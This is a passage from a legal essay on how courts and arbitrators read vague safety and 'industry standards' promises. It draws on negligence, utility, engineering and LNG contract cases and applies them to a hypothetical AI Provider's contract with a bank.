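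The CJEU may also have set a stricter security standard for the EU police agency Europol, which has its own regulation. An article on Mondaq interprets the court's March 2024 ruling in *Kočner* as implying a "result obligation", in contrast to the best effort that the GDPR requires. If this is right, Europol's duty is closer to that of the contractor at Robin Rigg, which had promised a result, than to that of the Bulgarian tax agency.

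### Weighing cost against risk

The GDPR makes cost relevant but provides no method for weighing it against risk. The best-known method comes from American negligence law, in the Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947), a case about a barge.

In January 1944, men from a tug in New York harbour adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. The bargee who looked after her had left 21 hours before the accident, and later made up a story to explain his absence. The *Anna C* sank with her cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether her owner had been careless in leaving her unattended, which would reduce the damages it could recover.

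Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He concluded that an owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who failed to take a precaution was negligent if B was less than P multiplied by L. Hand thought it fair to require a bargee on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, where the January days were short and crews were constantly moving barges in and out. The *Anna C*'s owner therefore could not recover in full for the sinking.

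To apply the test to the Provider, suppose that a serious fraud through the Model would cost $5 million, and that the chance of one in any year is 10% without a particular filter and 2% with it. The filter reduces the expected loss from $500,000 a year to $100,000, a saving of $400,000. If it costs $200,000 a year, the Provider is negligent to go without it. A second filter that costs $150,000 a year and cuts the remaining chance from 2% to 1% would save only $50,000 a year, so the Provider can reasonably leave it out. If a fraud then happens that the second filter would have stopped, the bank has no claim for its $5 million loss.

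The calculation depends on reliable probabilities. Banks have long records of ordinary fraud, but nobody has such records for a new kind of AI model. That may not matter much when the stakes are moderate. With $5 million at risk, the first filter pays for itself if it cuts the annual chance of a fraud by at least four percentage points, and a judge might feel able to decide whether it does. If the possible loss were $10 billion, the same filter would pay for itself by preventing one such loss every 50,000 years. No evidence from past incidents could establish whether it did. Each side could hire an expert to defend a probability that gave the answer it wanted, and the judge would have little basis for choosing between them.

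Hand's opinion compared what made an accident more likely that day with the inconvenience of keeping a man on board, without putting a figure on anything, and most judges who apply the test do something similar. This comparison works when the precaution is cheap and the danger is familiar. Ocean Bank, for example, could have telephoned Patco. The comparison helps much less with an expensive precaution against something that has never happened, such as months of extra testing for a dangerous ability that a model may not have.

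### What experts contribute

Lawyers usually rely on expert witnesses to show how large a risk was and what a firm could have done about it. Patco's expert testified that keylogging was a persistent problem in the financial industry, and that all her other banking clients with the same software used manual reviews or some other extra measure. Her evidence showed that such measures were practical and that Ocean Bank was unusual in not using them.

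Choice's expert helped his client less. He wrote that analysing transactions "could be a very effective aid" against fraud, but an effective measure is not necessarily one that every reasonable bank must take. He also conceded that dual control could be a reasonable procedure in the circumstances. An expert for the bank suing the Provider would have to go further and say that comparable companies were using better safeguards at the time of the fraud, or could easily have used them. How much weight common practice should carry is a separate question, and Hand left open whether custom might excuse a bargee who went ashore at night.

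Courts do not always need expert evidence to decide whether safety measures were reasonable. The Eighth Circuit rejected Choice's argument that only expert testimony could establish reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. It had relied on a BancorpSouth executive's account of normal practice over his thirty years in banking. The CJEU held that national courts need not order an expert report in every case, since a recent review by an independent authority may make one unnecessary. But a judge cannot treat a favourable report as conclusive, and under the GDPR an approved certificate is likewise one piece of evidence. A Provider that had passed an outside audit would be in a stronger position, but on this approach the judge would still have to look at what its safeguards did.

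### Claims that rest on a contract

The First Circuit and the Eighth Circuit applied Article 4A, the CJEU applied the GDPR, and Hand applied the general law of negligence. None of these courts was interpreting a promise like the specimen clause. Agreements still mattered in the payment cases, because Article 4A concerns security procedures that the bank and its customer have agreed, and because Choice had signed a waiver, but the statute limited their effect. Ocean Bank's online banking agreement made the bank liable only for gross negligence and capped that liability at six months of fees. The First Circuit did not rely on that term in deciding whether the procedure was reasonable. In an ordinary contract claim, the same term could have defeated Patco or left it with very little.

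The First Circuit also revived Patco's breach of contract claim, because a contract could in theory hold the bank to a higher standard than the statute did. The court did not decide whether Patco's contract did so.

Rulings based on the contract's own words are less informative. The law professor Charlotte Tschider reviews several in *Locking Down “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Duty* (2023). After a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, a federal court in Maryland allowed a claim to proceed on a promise of "reasonable organizational, technical and administrative measures" to protect customers' data. In *Finesse Express v Total Quality Logistics*, a federal court in Ohio did the same for a promise to treat information "as confidential", and left the claimants to prove later that poor security broke that promise. Such wording can therefore support a claim, but neither court explained what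 it required.

Tschider found no data breach case analysing the duty that had survived a motion to dismiss, an early request to throw out a claim before the parties exchange evidence. Some claims fail because the claimant cannot show a sufficiently concrete injury, and many others settle. Even when neither happens, judges tend to discuss security in general terms. She evidently did not count the bank transfer cases, where judges had a statutory list of factors to apply. A contract claim that gets further can still fail because of the type of loss, as one did in *Silverpop*. In *LabMD*, a regulator's order requiring reasonable security was too vague to enforce.

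### Tschider's two-part test

Tschider thinks courts could define "reasonable" security more precisely by dividing the duty into two parts. The static part consists of standard practices, which a court can take from industry standards and legislation. The dynamic part depends on the risks the particular organisation faced and how it responded. She wants to distinguish careful organisations that suffer a sophisticated attack from those that neglected their security, since either can be breached.

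She gives the example of an imaginary phone company, Gatos Mobile, whose service fails when hackers flood its servers with traffic. Gatos monitored its network, but not often enough to stop the attack in time. An industry standard might well have required monitoring, but probably wouldn't have specified how often. Gatos could therefore satisfy the static part of the test but fail the dynamic part, if it should have known to check more often. The test also fits the Patco case. Ocean Bank had bought a product designed to comply with the regulators' 2005 guidance, but lost because of how it used the product.

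The dynamic part is still a question of reasonableness. Gatos cannot find out in advance how often it has to check its network, so dividing the standard in two does not remove the cost that Kaplow identified. Tschider could fairly answer that an agreed baseline narrows the dispute. In Choice's case, both sides accepted the 2005 guidance and argued mainly about what the bank should have done beyond it. But that guidance covered a fairly mature technology and was still probably inadequate within five years. Safeguards for a new AI model may have no agreed baseline, in which case almost everything would depend on the dynamic part.

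Other scholars would abandon reasonableness. Tschider cites Justin Hurwitz, who has described liability for cyberattacks as a "classic case" for strict liability, under which an organisation pays for the harm however careful it was. Supporters argue that reasonable conduct is too hard to identify in this field, and that organisations can insure against the cost. Tschider takes no position because she is trying to improve the existing law. Two companies can achieve the same effect as strict liability between themselves, without legislation, by agreeing to a fitness warranty like E.ON's, but the bank would have to persuade the Provider to sign one.

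## What does a promise to follow industry standards require in engineering contracts?

The specimen clause requires safeguards that are both reasonable and "consistent with industry standards". Electricity companies, builders and gas exporters have relied on similar promises for decades, usually with a longer definition attached. Their disputes show that the phrase holds the promisor to what its peers do, but also tends to protect a promisor who followed common practice, even if that practice was wrong.

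### Good Utility Practice

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the transmission of electricity between US states, makes utilities open their power lines to other companies on standard terms. FERC's *Pro Forma OATT* (2021), the "open access transmission tariff" that contains those terms, requires a utility to plan, build, operate and maintain its system in line with "Good Utility Practice".

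The utility can comply with the definition in two ways. It can follow any practice that a significant portion of the industry used or approved during the relevant period. It can also use an unusual practice if someone exercising reasonable judgment, on the facts known at the time, could have expected it to achieve the desired result at a reasonable cost, consistent with good business practices, reliability, safety and speed. Under the definition, Good Utility Practice need not be the optimum method and includes practices that are acceptable in the region. Private contracts often borrow this language. Law Insider's *Prudent LNG Practice definition*, an entry in an online library of contract clauses, includes a definition of "Prudent Utility Practice" with the same two alternatives in almost the same words.

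Nearly every part of the definition helps the utility. Suppose 25 of a region's 40 utilities cut back the trees along their lines every three years, and the other 15 do it every five. If a branch last cut four years ago falls on a line and blacks out a factory, the factory's owner can prove that most utilities would have cut it in time and still lose, because 15 out of 40 is probably a significant portion.

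If the utility cut its trees only every eight years, and no other utility in the region waited that long, it would have to rely on the second alternative and explain why eight years was reasonable. Slow-growing trees or regular drone inspections might justify the interval, but the utility would struggle to defend it if it had simply stopped paying for the work.

The references to time rule out hindsight. The utility has to justify its decision only on the facts known when it made it, even though the right precaution usually looks obvious after an accident. A claimant would reply that reasonable judgment includes finding out the obvious facts, so a utility that never inspected its lines could hardly rely on its own ignorance.

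Because the definition accepts several methods and not only the optimum one, an expert who shows that a better method existed has not shown a breach. Choice Escrow's expert had much the same difficulty when he testified that analysing transactions could be very effective. An expert challenging a utility's conduct has to show that no significant part of the industry was doing what the utility did, and that no sensible engineer could have defended it.

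A drafter who wants a stricter standard than this can describe a type of firm instead of a practice. The Robin Rigg contract used the standard of a "fully skilled contractor", and the British facilities management terms refer to "a leading company". A judge applying those words can ask what such a firm would have done in the circumstances, which may be more than most firms did. Under FERC's wording, a judge would first establish what utilities were actually doing, and safety is one of several considerations, along with cost and speed.

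### Sharing a nuclear plant

Nuclear power stations cost so much that several utilities often share one, with one owner building and running it for all of them. The others pay their share but do not control the work, so they are likely plaintiffs when the work goes badly.

Houston Lighting & Power (HL&P) managed the South Texas Nuclear Project, in which the City of Austin was a partner. In December 1982, the state's Public Utility Commission concluded in an HL&P rate case that the company had mismanaged the project, and indicated that HL&P might not be able to recover its whole investment. In January 1983, Austin sued for a refund of its investment, according to a filing by Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power, a group that intervened in the plant's federal licensing case.

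Austin alleged fraud, breach of the contract to build the plant, and violation of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The trial court entered a take-nothing judgment, so Austin recovered no money, according to the 1992 appeal opinion in *City of Austin v Houston Lighting & Power* (available on Leagle). Austin appealed on six grounds, apparently without success.

So a partner can lose a contract claim even after a regulator has found mismanagement, partly because the burden of proof differs. In a rate case, the utility has to justify its spending before it can charge customers for it, whereas Austin had to prove that HL&P had broken a promise.

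The evidence of mismanagement was also disputed from the start. Kilday, a reporter in the *Houston Chronicle*'s Austin bureau, wrote shortly before the commission's decision that the official advising it had found the evidence about South Texas "inconclusive" but had been harsher about HL&P's handling of Allens Creek, another nuclear project. The commission went further than its adviser. The take-nothing judgment for HL&P does not establish that it ran the project well or show which part of Austin's case was weakest. Even so, Austin had the burden of proof, and it had good reason to worry when the commission and its adviser differed over the same evidence.

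### A standard with a mistake in it

In *MT Højgaard v E.ON*, the Robin Rigg case, the court decided who pays when an industry standard is itself wrong, a question that Good Utility Practice leaves open. The contractor, MT Højgaard (MTH), had promised both to follow good industry practice and to achieve a result, and the outcome depended on the promise to achieve a result.

Each turbine at Robin Rigg stands on a steel tube called a monopile. A transition piece weighing some 120 tonnes connects the monopile to the structure above. Grout between the two has to keep the transition piece from sliding down. Engineers can add ridges called shear keys to improve the grip, but these can reduce the steel's resistance to fatigue. MTH left them out because a formula in J101, the international design standard, indicated that friction alone would be more than enough.

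The formula depended partly on the roughness of the steel. J101 gave the height of the surface irregularities as 0.00037 times the radius of the pile, which is about three-quarters of a millimetre for a pile four metres across. The correct figure was about a tenth of that, so the steel was much smoother than the designers assumed and the joints had much less grip.

The contract required MTH to appoint an independent accredited body to evaluate the design. MTH chose Det Norske Veritas (DNV), the Norwegian certification agency that published J101, and DNV approved the design without noticing the error in its own formula. MTH finished the work in February 2009. That year, similar joints began to fail at the Egmond aan Zee wind farm, and DNV rechecked the formula and found the error. It wrote to MTH and others in the industry on 28 September 2009. Seven months later, the transition pieces at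 Robin Rigg began to slip.

E.ON would almost certainly have lost if it had relied on a Good Utility Practice clause, because J101 was the recognised standard when MTH designed the foundations and nobody involved knew about the error.

E.ON's case relied on one sentence in its Technical Requirements, a long engineering document attached to the contract. The sentence required a foundation design that would last 20 years with no planned replacements. The contract measured fitness for purpose against the Employer's Requirements, which included the Technical Requirements. E.ON argued that these definitions made the sentence a binding promise.

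The trial judge accepted E.ON's argument in 2014. The Court of Appeal reversed him a year later because it thought the sentence was inconsistent with the rest of the contract, which repeatedly required MTH to follow J101. Lord Justice Jackson called the sentence "too slender a thread" to support a 20-year warranty. The UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision, so MTH had to pay for the repairs.

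Lord Neuberger, who gave the judgment, did not think that J101 conflicted with the 20-year requirement. The Technical Requirements were labelled as minimum requirements and made MTH responsible for identifying where the design had to be more rigorous. MTH could therefore comply with both by treating J101 as a minimum and improving on it where necessary. He would have reached the same conclusion without that wording, because a designer who assumed smoother steel than J101 specified would not have breached J101.

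This was hard on MTH, which had no particular reason to doubt the figure. Lord Neuberger relied on older cases in which contractors had agreed both to follow a design and to achieve a result that the design made impossible. In an 1886 case, a manufacturer cast iron cylinders to the customer's plans, which made a flaw inevitable. The manufacturer was still liable because it had promised that the cylinders would withstand a stated pressure. Scottish shipbuilders lost a similar case over a ship that could not carry the promised 1,800 tons. Lord Neuberger said that British and Canadian courts generally give full effect to the promised result, since the contractor chose to accept the risk.

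American courts may be more favorable to contractors. In one of the Canadian cases he discussed, a builder whose roofs were defective argued that it had guaranteed them only as far as the customer's specifications allowed. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this argument, although a New York decision had supported it. A customer suing in New York might therefore have a harder case if it had chosen the standard itself, as E.ON had chosen J101.

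The contract also weakened the 20-year promise by limiting E.ON's remedies for defects, except in cases of misconduct, to 24 months after E.ON took over the works. Lord Neuberger suspected the promise meant that the foundations had been *designed* to last 20 years, in which case E.ON had 24 months to discover that the design was inadequate. He did not have to decide, because MTH was in breach on either reading and the joints had failed within the 24 months.

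A design life still involves some risk of failure. J101 aimed for an annual probability of failure between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, which over 20 years comes to between one in 500 and one in 5,000. Lord Neuberger thought the parties had accepted this level of risk if the promise concerned the design.

If the bank and the Provider had agreed only on "industry standards" and the whole industry had made the same mistake, the bank would bear the loss. The Provider would bear it if it had promised a result, and might bear it if the contract made industry standards a minimum and another clause set a higher requirement.

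### The reasonable and prudent operator

Oil and gas companies often promise to act as a "reasonable and prudent operator". Law Insider's *reasonable and prudent operator* includes a typical definition from the liquefied natural gas trade. The operator must show the skill, diligence, prudence and foresight ordinarily expected from a skilled and experienced operator in similar circumstances, while "seeking in good faith to perform its contractual obligations". This good-faith requirement, which FERC's definition lacks, may lead a tribunal to examine why the operator acted as it did.

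The phrase was costly for Venture Global, an American company that exports LNG from Calcasieu Pass in Louisiana. Before building the plant, it signed long-term supply contracts with several energy companies, whose commitments supported the project. The Portuguese company Galp agreed in 2018 to buy a million tonnes a year for 20 years. Deliveries under these contracts would begin only when the plant reached its "commercial operation date". Until then, Venture Global could sell the gas it produced while testing the plant to anyone.

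Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 then pushed gas prices far above those in the contracts. Venture Global kept selling cargoes on the open market and did not declare commercial operations until 15 April 2025. It blamed the delay on the plant's novel modular design and power supply problems. Shell replied that a plant shipping so much gas was obviously working. According to the law firm Bracewell (2025), consultants hired by Shell counted 330 cargoes sold on the open market and put the resulting gain at $3.5 billion.

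Seven customers brought arbitrations. Four have led to published outcomes, and Venture Global has won two of them:

- Shell lost in August 2025.
- BP won in October 2025. The tribunal found that Venture Global had failed both to declare commercial operations in good time and to act as a reasonable and prudent operator, as Williams (2025), in *BP Wins Arbitration Case Against Venture Global Over LNG Cargoes*, reported from the company's regulatory filing.
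- Repsol, of Spain, lost in January 2026. Bracewell (2026) reports that its tribunal found that Venture Global had acted as a reasonable and prudent operator in declaring the plant operational in April 2025.
- Galp won in October 2026, on the ground that Venture Global had delayed the declaration. Marcellus Drilling News' *Tribunal Says Venture Global Stiffed Galp on Calcasieu Pass LNG* (2026), an account openly sympathetic to the buyers, says that Galp's damages are capped at $170 million and that a hearing to set them will follow in 2027 or 2028. Jornal de Negócios' *Indemnização à Galp por incumprimento no fornecimento de GNL* (2026) adds that Galp's supply contract remains in force.

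Unipec, the trading arm of China's Sinopec, settled instead of waiting for a ruling.

### Wording or evidence?

Early commentators disagreed about why BP won its arbitration against Venture Global and Shell lost. The bank Citi thought tighter language in BP's contract had probably contributed, according to Gas Processing News' *Venture Global shares sink as bp's arbitration win renews worries* (2025). Enyo Law's *Divergent Outcomes in LNG Arbitrations* (2025) ruled out differences in wording because Venture Global's chief executive, Mike Sabel, had told investors that the remaining cases involved "the same contracts". That left differences in how the tribunals read the contract or how the parties ran their cases, and the law firm called the reasons unclear.

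Sabel's remark is weak evidence. He made it after Venture Global beat Shell, when it suited the company for every contract to be the same. Argus Media reported that he said the similarity made further wins likely, but Venture Global then lost to BP. Bracewell later wrote, more cautiously, that nobody outside the cases knows whether the terms were identical, although all the contracts seem to derive from standard industry forms.

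Much of what is public about Shell's case comes from its attempt to overturn the award in New York's Supreme Court, which is a trial court. *Shell NA LNG LLC v Venture Global Calcasieu Pass, LLC* (2026) describes a dispute more about how the contract defined the start date than about an operator's prudence. Shell had wanted a fixed date, but Venture Global resisted, and they agreed on a set of conditions instead. The plant had to be complete and commissioned, including any "ramp up period", and able to deliver enough gas of the right quality to meet the contract, and Venture Global had to give notice. Shell said that the plant had met the conditions by 24 October 2022, but the arbitrators unanimously found no breach.

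That makes Shell's case a poor comparison for BP's. Shell's tribunal could reject the claim by finding that the plant was not ready on one particular day in 2022. BP's tribunal held that the declaration came too late, which could be true even if the plant was not ready in October 2022, so both tribunals might have been right.

BP's and Repsol's results are much harder to reconcile. Two tribunals considered the same operator, the same plant and the same phrase, and disagreed about whether Venture Global had been reasonable and prudent. Perhaps BP's contract tied the standard to a timetable and Repsol's did not, or BP produced better documents. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the awards. The split suggests that the phrase leaves enough room for capable arbitrators to reach opposite conclusions.

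These cases are only a partial guide to safety promises, because the published accounts mention no allegation that anyone was in danger. The tribunals had to decide when a plant was ready, not how much accident risk was acceptable. The buyers' losses are also easier to measure than most safety losses, because gas has a market price.

Another difference is that Venture Global made more money while its plant was officially unfinished, so it had reason to emphasise every fault, whereas a company under pressure to launch an AI model has reason to play down the model's faults.

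Some features of the Calcasieu Pass dispute carry over to AI. In both settings, the promisor runs the system, holds most of the records and profits from its own view of whether the system is ready. Novelty also makes comparison difficult. If Calcasieu Pass was an unusual design, the history of conventional plants was of limited use in deciding how long testing should take. This problem may be worse for new AI models. Shell would have had a much simpler case if it had obtained the fixed date it asked for, which illustrates Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards.

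### When the experts disagree

A disagreement between respectable experts usually helps the defendant under an industry-practice clause. The claimant has the burden of proof, and if two competent engineers would have done different things, both methods may be acceptable. Suppose the bank's expert says the Provider should have checked suspicious conversations within an hour, and the Provider's expert says many good companies check them the next day. The judge might prefer the first approach and still find for the Provider under wording like FERC's. The bank needs evidence that almost no companies waited until the next day, or that the Provider had no defensible reason for waiting.

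Shell's arbitration shows the value of a witness who followed the project before the dispute began. The tribunal heard 26 witnesses over two weeks, 15 of them called by Shell. One of the other 11 was an independent engineer whom Venture Global had hired to report monthly on the plant's progress. He testified that declaring commercial operations in October 2022 would have been premature, and his reports from around that time supported this. The arbitrators found him "honest and credible". His evidence was one of several grounds for their decision, but the court's account does not make clear how much weight they gave it.

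Shell responded by questioning his independence. It suspected that Venture Global had influenced his reports, and twice during the hearing it asked for his communications with the company, but the tribunal refused both times. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Shell then told the New York court that Venture Global had avoided disclosure through "a series of misleading statements". Justice Cohen called the accusation speculation and would not order the disclosure that the arbitrators had refused. He also explained that arbitrators need only offer a barely plausible justification for an award, and that mistakes of fact or law are not a reason for a court to set it aside.

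If two tribunals believe different experts about the same plant, an appeal court will not normally decide which was right, so BP's award and Repsol's can both stand. In the payment cases, by contrast, the First and Eighth Circuits published their reasons, so later litigants can argue about the differences between Patco and Choice.

An independent expert is not always necessary. In *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers*, an electricity rate dispute, a company called SWEPCO had to show that its decision to build a power plant was prudent. An appeals court ruled against it, partly because it had not produced independent expert testimony. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that SWEPCO had met its burden, according to Justia. The case did not concern a contract, but it supports the idea that a company can defend a decision with evidence from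 its own people. This could help or hurt the bank. The Provider's engineers could defend its safeguards, but their internal messages could also be the best evidence against those safeguards.

E.ON avoided most of these difficulties because it had been promised a result and the joints had clearly failed. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the parties were arguing about what the contract meant, and the court did not need to decide what a careful engineer would have done.

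A promise like the one made to E.ON works best when anyone can see whether the promisor has kept it. If the joints had held and E.ON had sued over the design alone, the parties would again have had to call engineers to argue about the probability of failure over 20 years.

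## Does a vague clause end up meaning whatever the parties already do?

A promise to follow industry practice usually protects a company that does what its competitors do. A sceptic can argue that every vague clause ends up requiring only existing conduct, because the judge has to give the clause some meaning and the most readily available evidence is what the promisor and its rivals were already doing. On this view, a company that carries on as usual is never in breach. American commercial law gives this argument a good deal of support, but it is weaker where a contract requires the judge to compare the promisor with something other than its own habits.

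### The argument for collapse

"Reasonable and appropriate safeguards" does not identify any particular safeguard, so a judge will want evidence of what the parties meant, and an obvious source is how they behaved after signing. Under section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a course of performance arises when a contract calls for repeated performance and one side, knowing what the other is doing and having a chance to object, accepts it. The Code makes that behaviour relevant to the meaning of the agreement. Section 202(4) of the Restatement, which covers contracts of all kinds, gives it "great weight". If the Provider sends the bank a new version of the Model every few months, with a note saying that it tested the version for two weeks, and the bank installs each one without comment, the Provider can argue that both companies thought two weeks was reasonable.

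The bank can also lose a right by staying silent, because a party can waive a known right, meaning voluntarily give it up, through its conduct. Under Section 1-303, a course of performance can show that a party has waived or modified a term that the conduct contradicts. So even if the bank proves that the clause originally called for six weeks of testing, the Provider may reply that the bank gave up four of them by accepting several two-week tests. Customers may keep quiet because a complaint could sour a useful relationship, or because the person who reads the release notes is rarely the lawyer who negotiated the clause.

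Trade usage extends the argument from the two parties to their whole industry. The Code defines it as a practice that people in a trade observe so regularly that a party can expect it in the transaction, and treats it as part of the agreement even if the contract never mentions it. An industry can therefore lower its own duty. Suppose ten developers all test their models for six weeks. One cuts its testing to five, and can defend itself because the difference is small. Once most of the others have followed, five weeks is normal, and the first developer to try four has the same defence. The industry could get down to one week this way without anyone intending it.

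On this view, it makes no difference whether the judge compares the Provider with its own conduct or with its rivals'. The Provider will always match its own conduct, and its rivals will probably behave similarly because they are under the same pressure to release models quickly.

### How courts find trade usages

Defenders of the Code's approach have assumed that parties prove trade usages with independent evidence, such as expert witnesses or statistics, which would make it hard to invent a convenient one. The law professor Lisa Bernstein tested this assumption in *Custom in the Courts* (2015). She collected 173 disputes over sales of goods from 1970 to 2007 in which someone had raised a trade usage, and identified the evidence the parties had used in 103 of them.

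Parties mostly relied on their own testimony to prove a trade usage. In 63% of the trials where the court admitted evidence of a usage, the evidence came only from the parties and their employees. Fewer than a third of the trials where the court found a usage included any outside witness. Nobody produced statistics on how often people in the trade followed the practice. In a Montana case about used farm machinery, an employee of the seller who had worked with such machines for forty years answered "no" when asked whether sellers customarily gave warranties on used combine harvesters. Another agreed that his firm's policy was "pretty much standard", and the court found that the usage existed.

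Independent evidence did not seem to improve a party's chances. Courts found a usage in 85% of the trials with only party testimony and in 73% of those with an outside witness or a written trade code, a difference that was not statistically significant. Parties who raised a usage argument to resist summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, succeeded 71% of the time, usually with only an employee's affidavit.

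Some of the contracts were far more precise than the specimen clause. One required air conditioning whose cooling capacity "shall not be less than indicated", but the trade usage allowed reasonable variation. Another required the buyer to take at least 31,000 tons of phosphate a year, but the alleged usage treated all such quantities as estimates. Bernstein found six trials in which a usage conflicted with the plain meaning of the words. In five of them, the court either accepted the usage or indicated that the lower court should. If usage can turn a stated minimum into an estimate, it can probably also change what "reasonable" requires.

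Bernstein acknowledges that her sample has limits. It contains only reported decisions, and disputes in which both sides bring evidence about a usage are less likely to produce one. Over a third of the cases in which she could study the evidence concerned agriculture. Courts were also more sceptical of usage arguments in the nine cases where a party asked for summary judgment on what a contract meant. They let the argument go forward in four and rejected it in five, twice because of a clause in the contract.

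Bernstein concludes that judges should read contracts between businesses more literally, as New York's common law does. In a later talk, *The Myth Of Trade Usages* (2018), she complained that supporters of the Code's approach rely partly on ad hoc examples to show that generally known trade usages exist. Their reply to her earlier work, as Gillette (2004) summarises it, is that she has at most identified conditions in which looking to custom works badly. That is a fair answer about custom in general, but it does little to help the bank if those conditions hold in the market for AI models.

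Software companies have already used the technique. In *Mortenson v Timberline*, a Washington case in Bernstein's sample, a software seller defended a clause limiting its liability by producing licences from 15 well-known developers with similar clauses. McGowan (2002), in *Recognizing Usages of Trade*, considered whether a usage could even remove the warranty that software does not infringe anyone's rights. An AI developer could collect its rivals' licences just as easily. But these would show what the rivals promise, while a dispute over testing depends on what they do, which is much harder for an outsider to find out.

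### Limits on the argument

A course of performance requires the other party to know what is being done. The bank cannot acquiesce in short tests that nobody told it about, and customers see little of a developer's safety work. This is the strongest reply to the argument that a vague clause ends up meaning whatever the parties already do. But it gives customers an odd incentive not to ask for test reports, since a customer that asks for them and ignores them is worse off than one that never asked.

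The bank's acceptance is also ambiguous. It may have thought two weeks was enough, or that the shortfall was not worth disputing. Even if it considered two weeks enough for a minor update, it did not necessarily think the same of a new model with more dangerous abilities.

English courts avoid much of this problem because they don't use the parties' later conduct to interpret a written contract. In *James Miller v Whitworth Street Estates* (1970), Lord Reid said in the House of Lords that a contract might otherwise mean one thing when it was signed and something else a year later. The bank's silence could still count against it in England through waiver, or through estoppel, which stops a party from going back on an assurance that the other side has relied on.

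The Code also ranks the evidence, with express terms prevailing over a course of performance, which prevails over a trade usage. In principle, this ranking should stop conduct from replacing the bargain, but it protects precise terms better than vague ones. Two weeks of testing plainly contradicts a term requiring six weeks, but it does not plainly contradict a term requiring "reasonable" testing. Bernstein also found that courts tend to treat a usage as consistent with an express term unless it would "totally negate" the term.

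Many contracts contain a no-waiver clause, which says that a party does not lose a right by failing to enforce it. The clause is a better answer to the waiver argument than to the argument about meaning, because the Provider can still say that the accepted tests show what "reasonable" meant all along. Courts have sometimes held that a party can waive the no-waiver clause itself, but the Texas Supreme Court limited this in *Shields v Bradberry* (2017). A landlord had repeatedly accepted late rent under a lease that said this would not be a waiver, and the court held that the landlord did not give up the clause merely by doing what it allowed. Under the Code, a party can also usually withdraw a waiver for the future by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on it so heavily that withdrawal would be unjust. The bank may therefore still be able to object to a fifth short test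 after staying silent about four.

Section 1-302(b) of the Code bars parties from disclaiming the Code's obligations of good faith, diligence, reasonableness and care. Parties can choose standards for measuring those obligations only if the standards are not "manifestly unreasonable", which is a low bar. The section protects only duties that the Code itself imposes, not every promise that contains the word "reasonable", and the Code may not even govern the bank's licence. Bernstein adds that courts decide what is manifestly unreasonable partly by looking at trade usage, so a bad practice might pass the test if the whole industry shared it.

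### Custom in negligence and in contract

In negligence, common practice does not settle whether someone took reasonable care. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by Judge Learned Hand. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither heard the forecasts that would have sent it into shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand still held these owners liable. He accepted that reasonable care is usually what most people do, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

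A judge has less freedom to overrule an industry's practice when interpreting a contract than when deciding a negligence case. The law imposes a duty of care in negligence partly to protect people who had no chance to negotiate, whereas two companies can choose their own standard of performance and adjust the price to match. If they chose industry practice, a judge who demanded more would be giving the customer more than it paid for. Good Utility Practice is a standard of this kind, because it protects anything that a significant part of the industry does.

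The specimen clause has elements of both approaches. Its reference to industry standards favours a Provider that tested as briefly as its rivals, but it also includes the words "reasonable and appropriate", which the bank would argue bring in Hand's standard. The bank's customers would not need that argument if they sued in negligence, because they never agreed to any industry measure.

### Three Delaware earn-outs

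Buyers and sellers of companies have fought over this problem with a great deal of money at stake. In an earn-out, the buyer pays part of the price only if the business later reaches agreed targets, called milestones. The buyer runs the business by then, so the seller asks it to promise "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that case law on such promises is scarce because companies often settle the disputes privately. It also distinguishes two main types of clause, inward-facing clauses, which compare the buyer's efforts with its usual treatment of its own products, and outward-facing clauses, which compare them with what other companies would do.

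Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where judges of the Court of Chancery decide business disputes without a jury. In 2024 the court ruled on three earn-outs, in *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (Vice Chancellor Glasscock), *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Vice Chancellor Zurn) and *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*.

| Case | Efforts the buyer promised | Yardstick | Result |
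|---|---|---|---|
| *Himawan* | Those of "a company with substantially the same resources and expertise", with due regard to the effort and cost involved | Outward-facing: a hypothetical company in the buyer's position | No breach |
| *Alexion* | Those "typically used by biopharmaceutical companies similar in size and scope" for similar products, short of anything contrary to prudent business judgment | Outward-facing: a typical company of the buyer's kind | Breach |
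| *Fortis* | Those in line with the buyer's "usual practice" for "priority medical device products" of similar potential and at a similar stage | Inward-facing: the buyer's treatment of its own priority devices | Breach |

Cephalon bought Ception in 2010 for $250 million, plus up to $400 million if regulators approved Ception's antibody for asthma and for an inflammation of the oesophagus. The oesophagus trial had already gone badly, because patients on a placebo also reported feeling better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected three proposals for rescuing the oesophagus programme, and Cephalon dropped it in November 2011. Teva, which had just bought Cephalon, won approval for the antibody as an asthma treatment and paid the sellers $200 million, but did not revive the oesophagus programme. One Teva manager asked in an email whether the $200 million still payable for the oesophagus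 drug might be the "killer".

The sellers compared Teva with some of the world's largest drug companies, which had kept working on treatments for the same disease. Glasscock found the comparison "unworkable" because no other company had faced the same conditions. He asked instead what a reasonable company with the buyer's resources would have done, counting the milestone payments among its costs. The buyer had to go ahead only if a reasonable company in its place would have done so out of self-interest.

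The sellers objected that this reading gave them little protection, because it only stopped the buyer from acting against its own interests. Glasscock replied that this was all they had bargained for. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in January 2025, as Price (2025) reported in *Del. Justices Reject Investor Suit Over Dropped Drug Prospect*.

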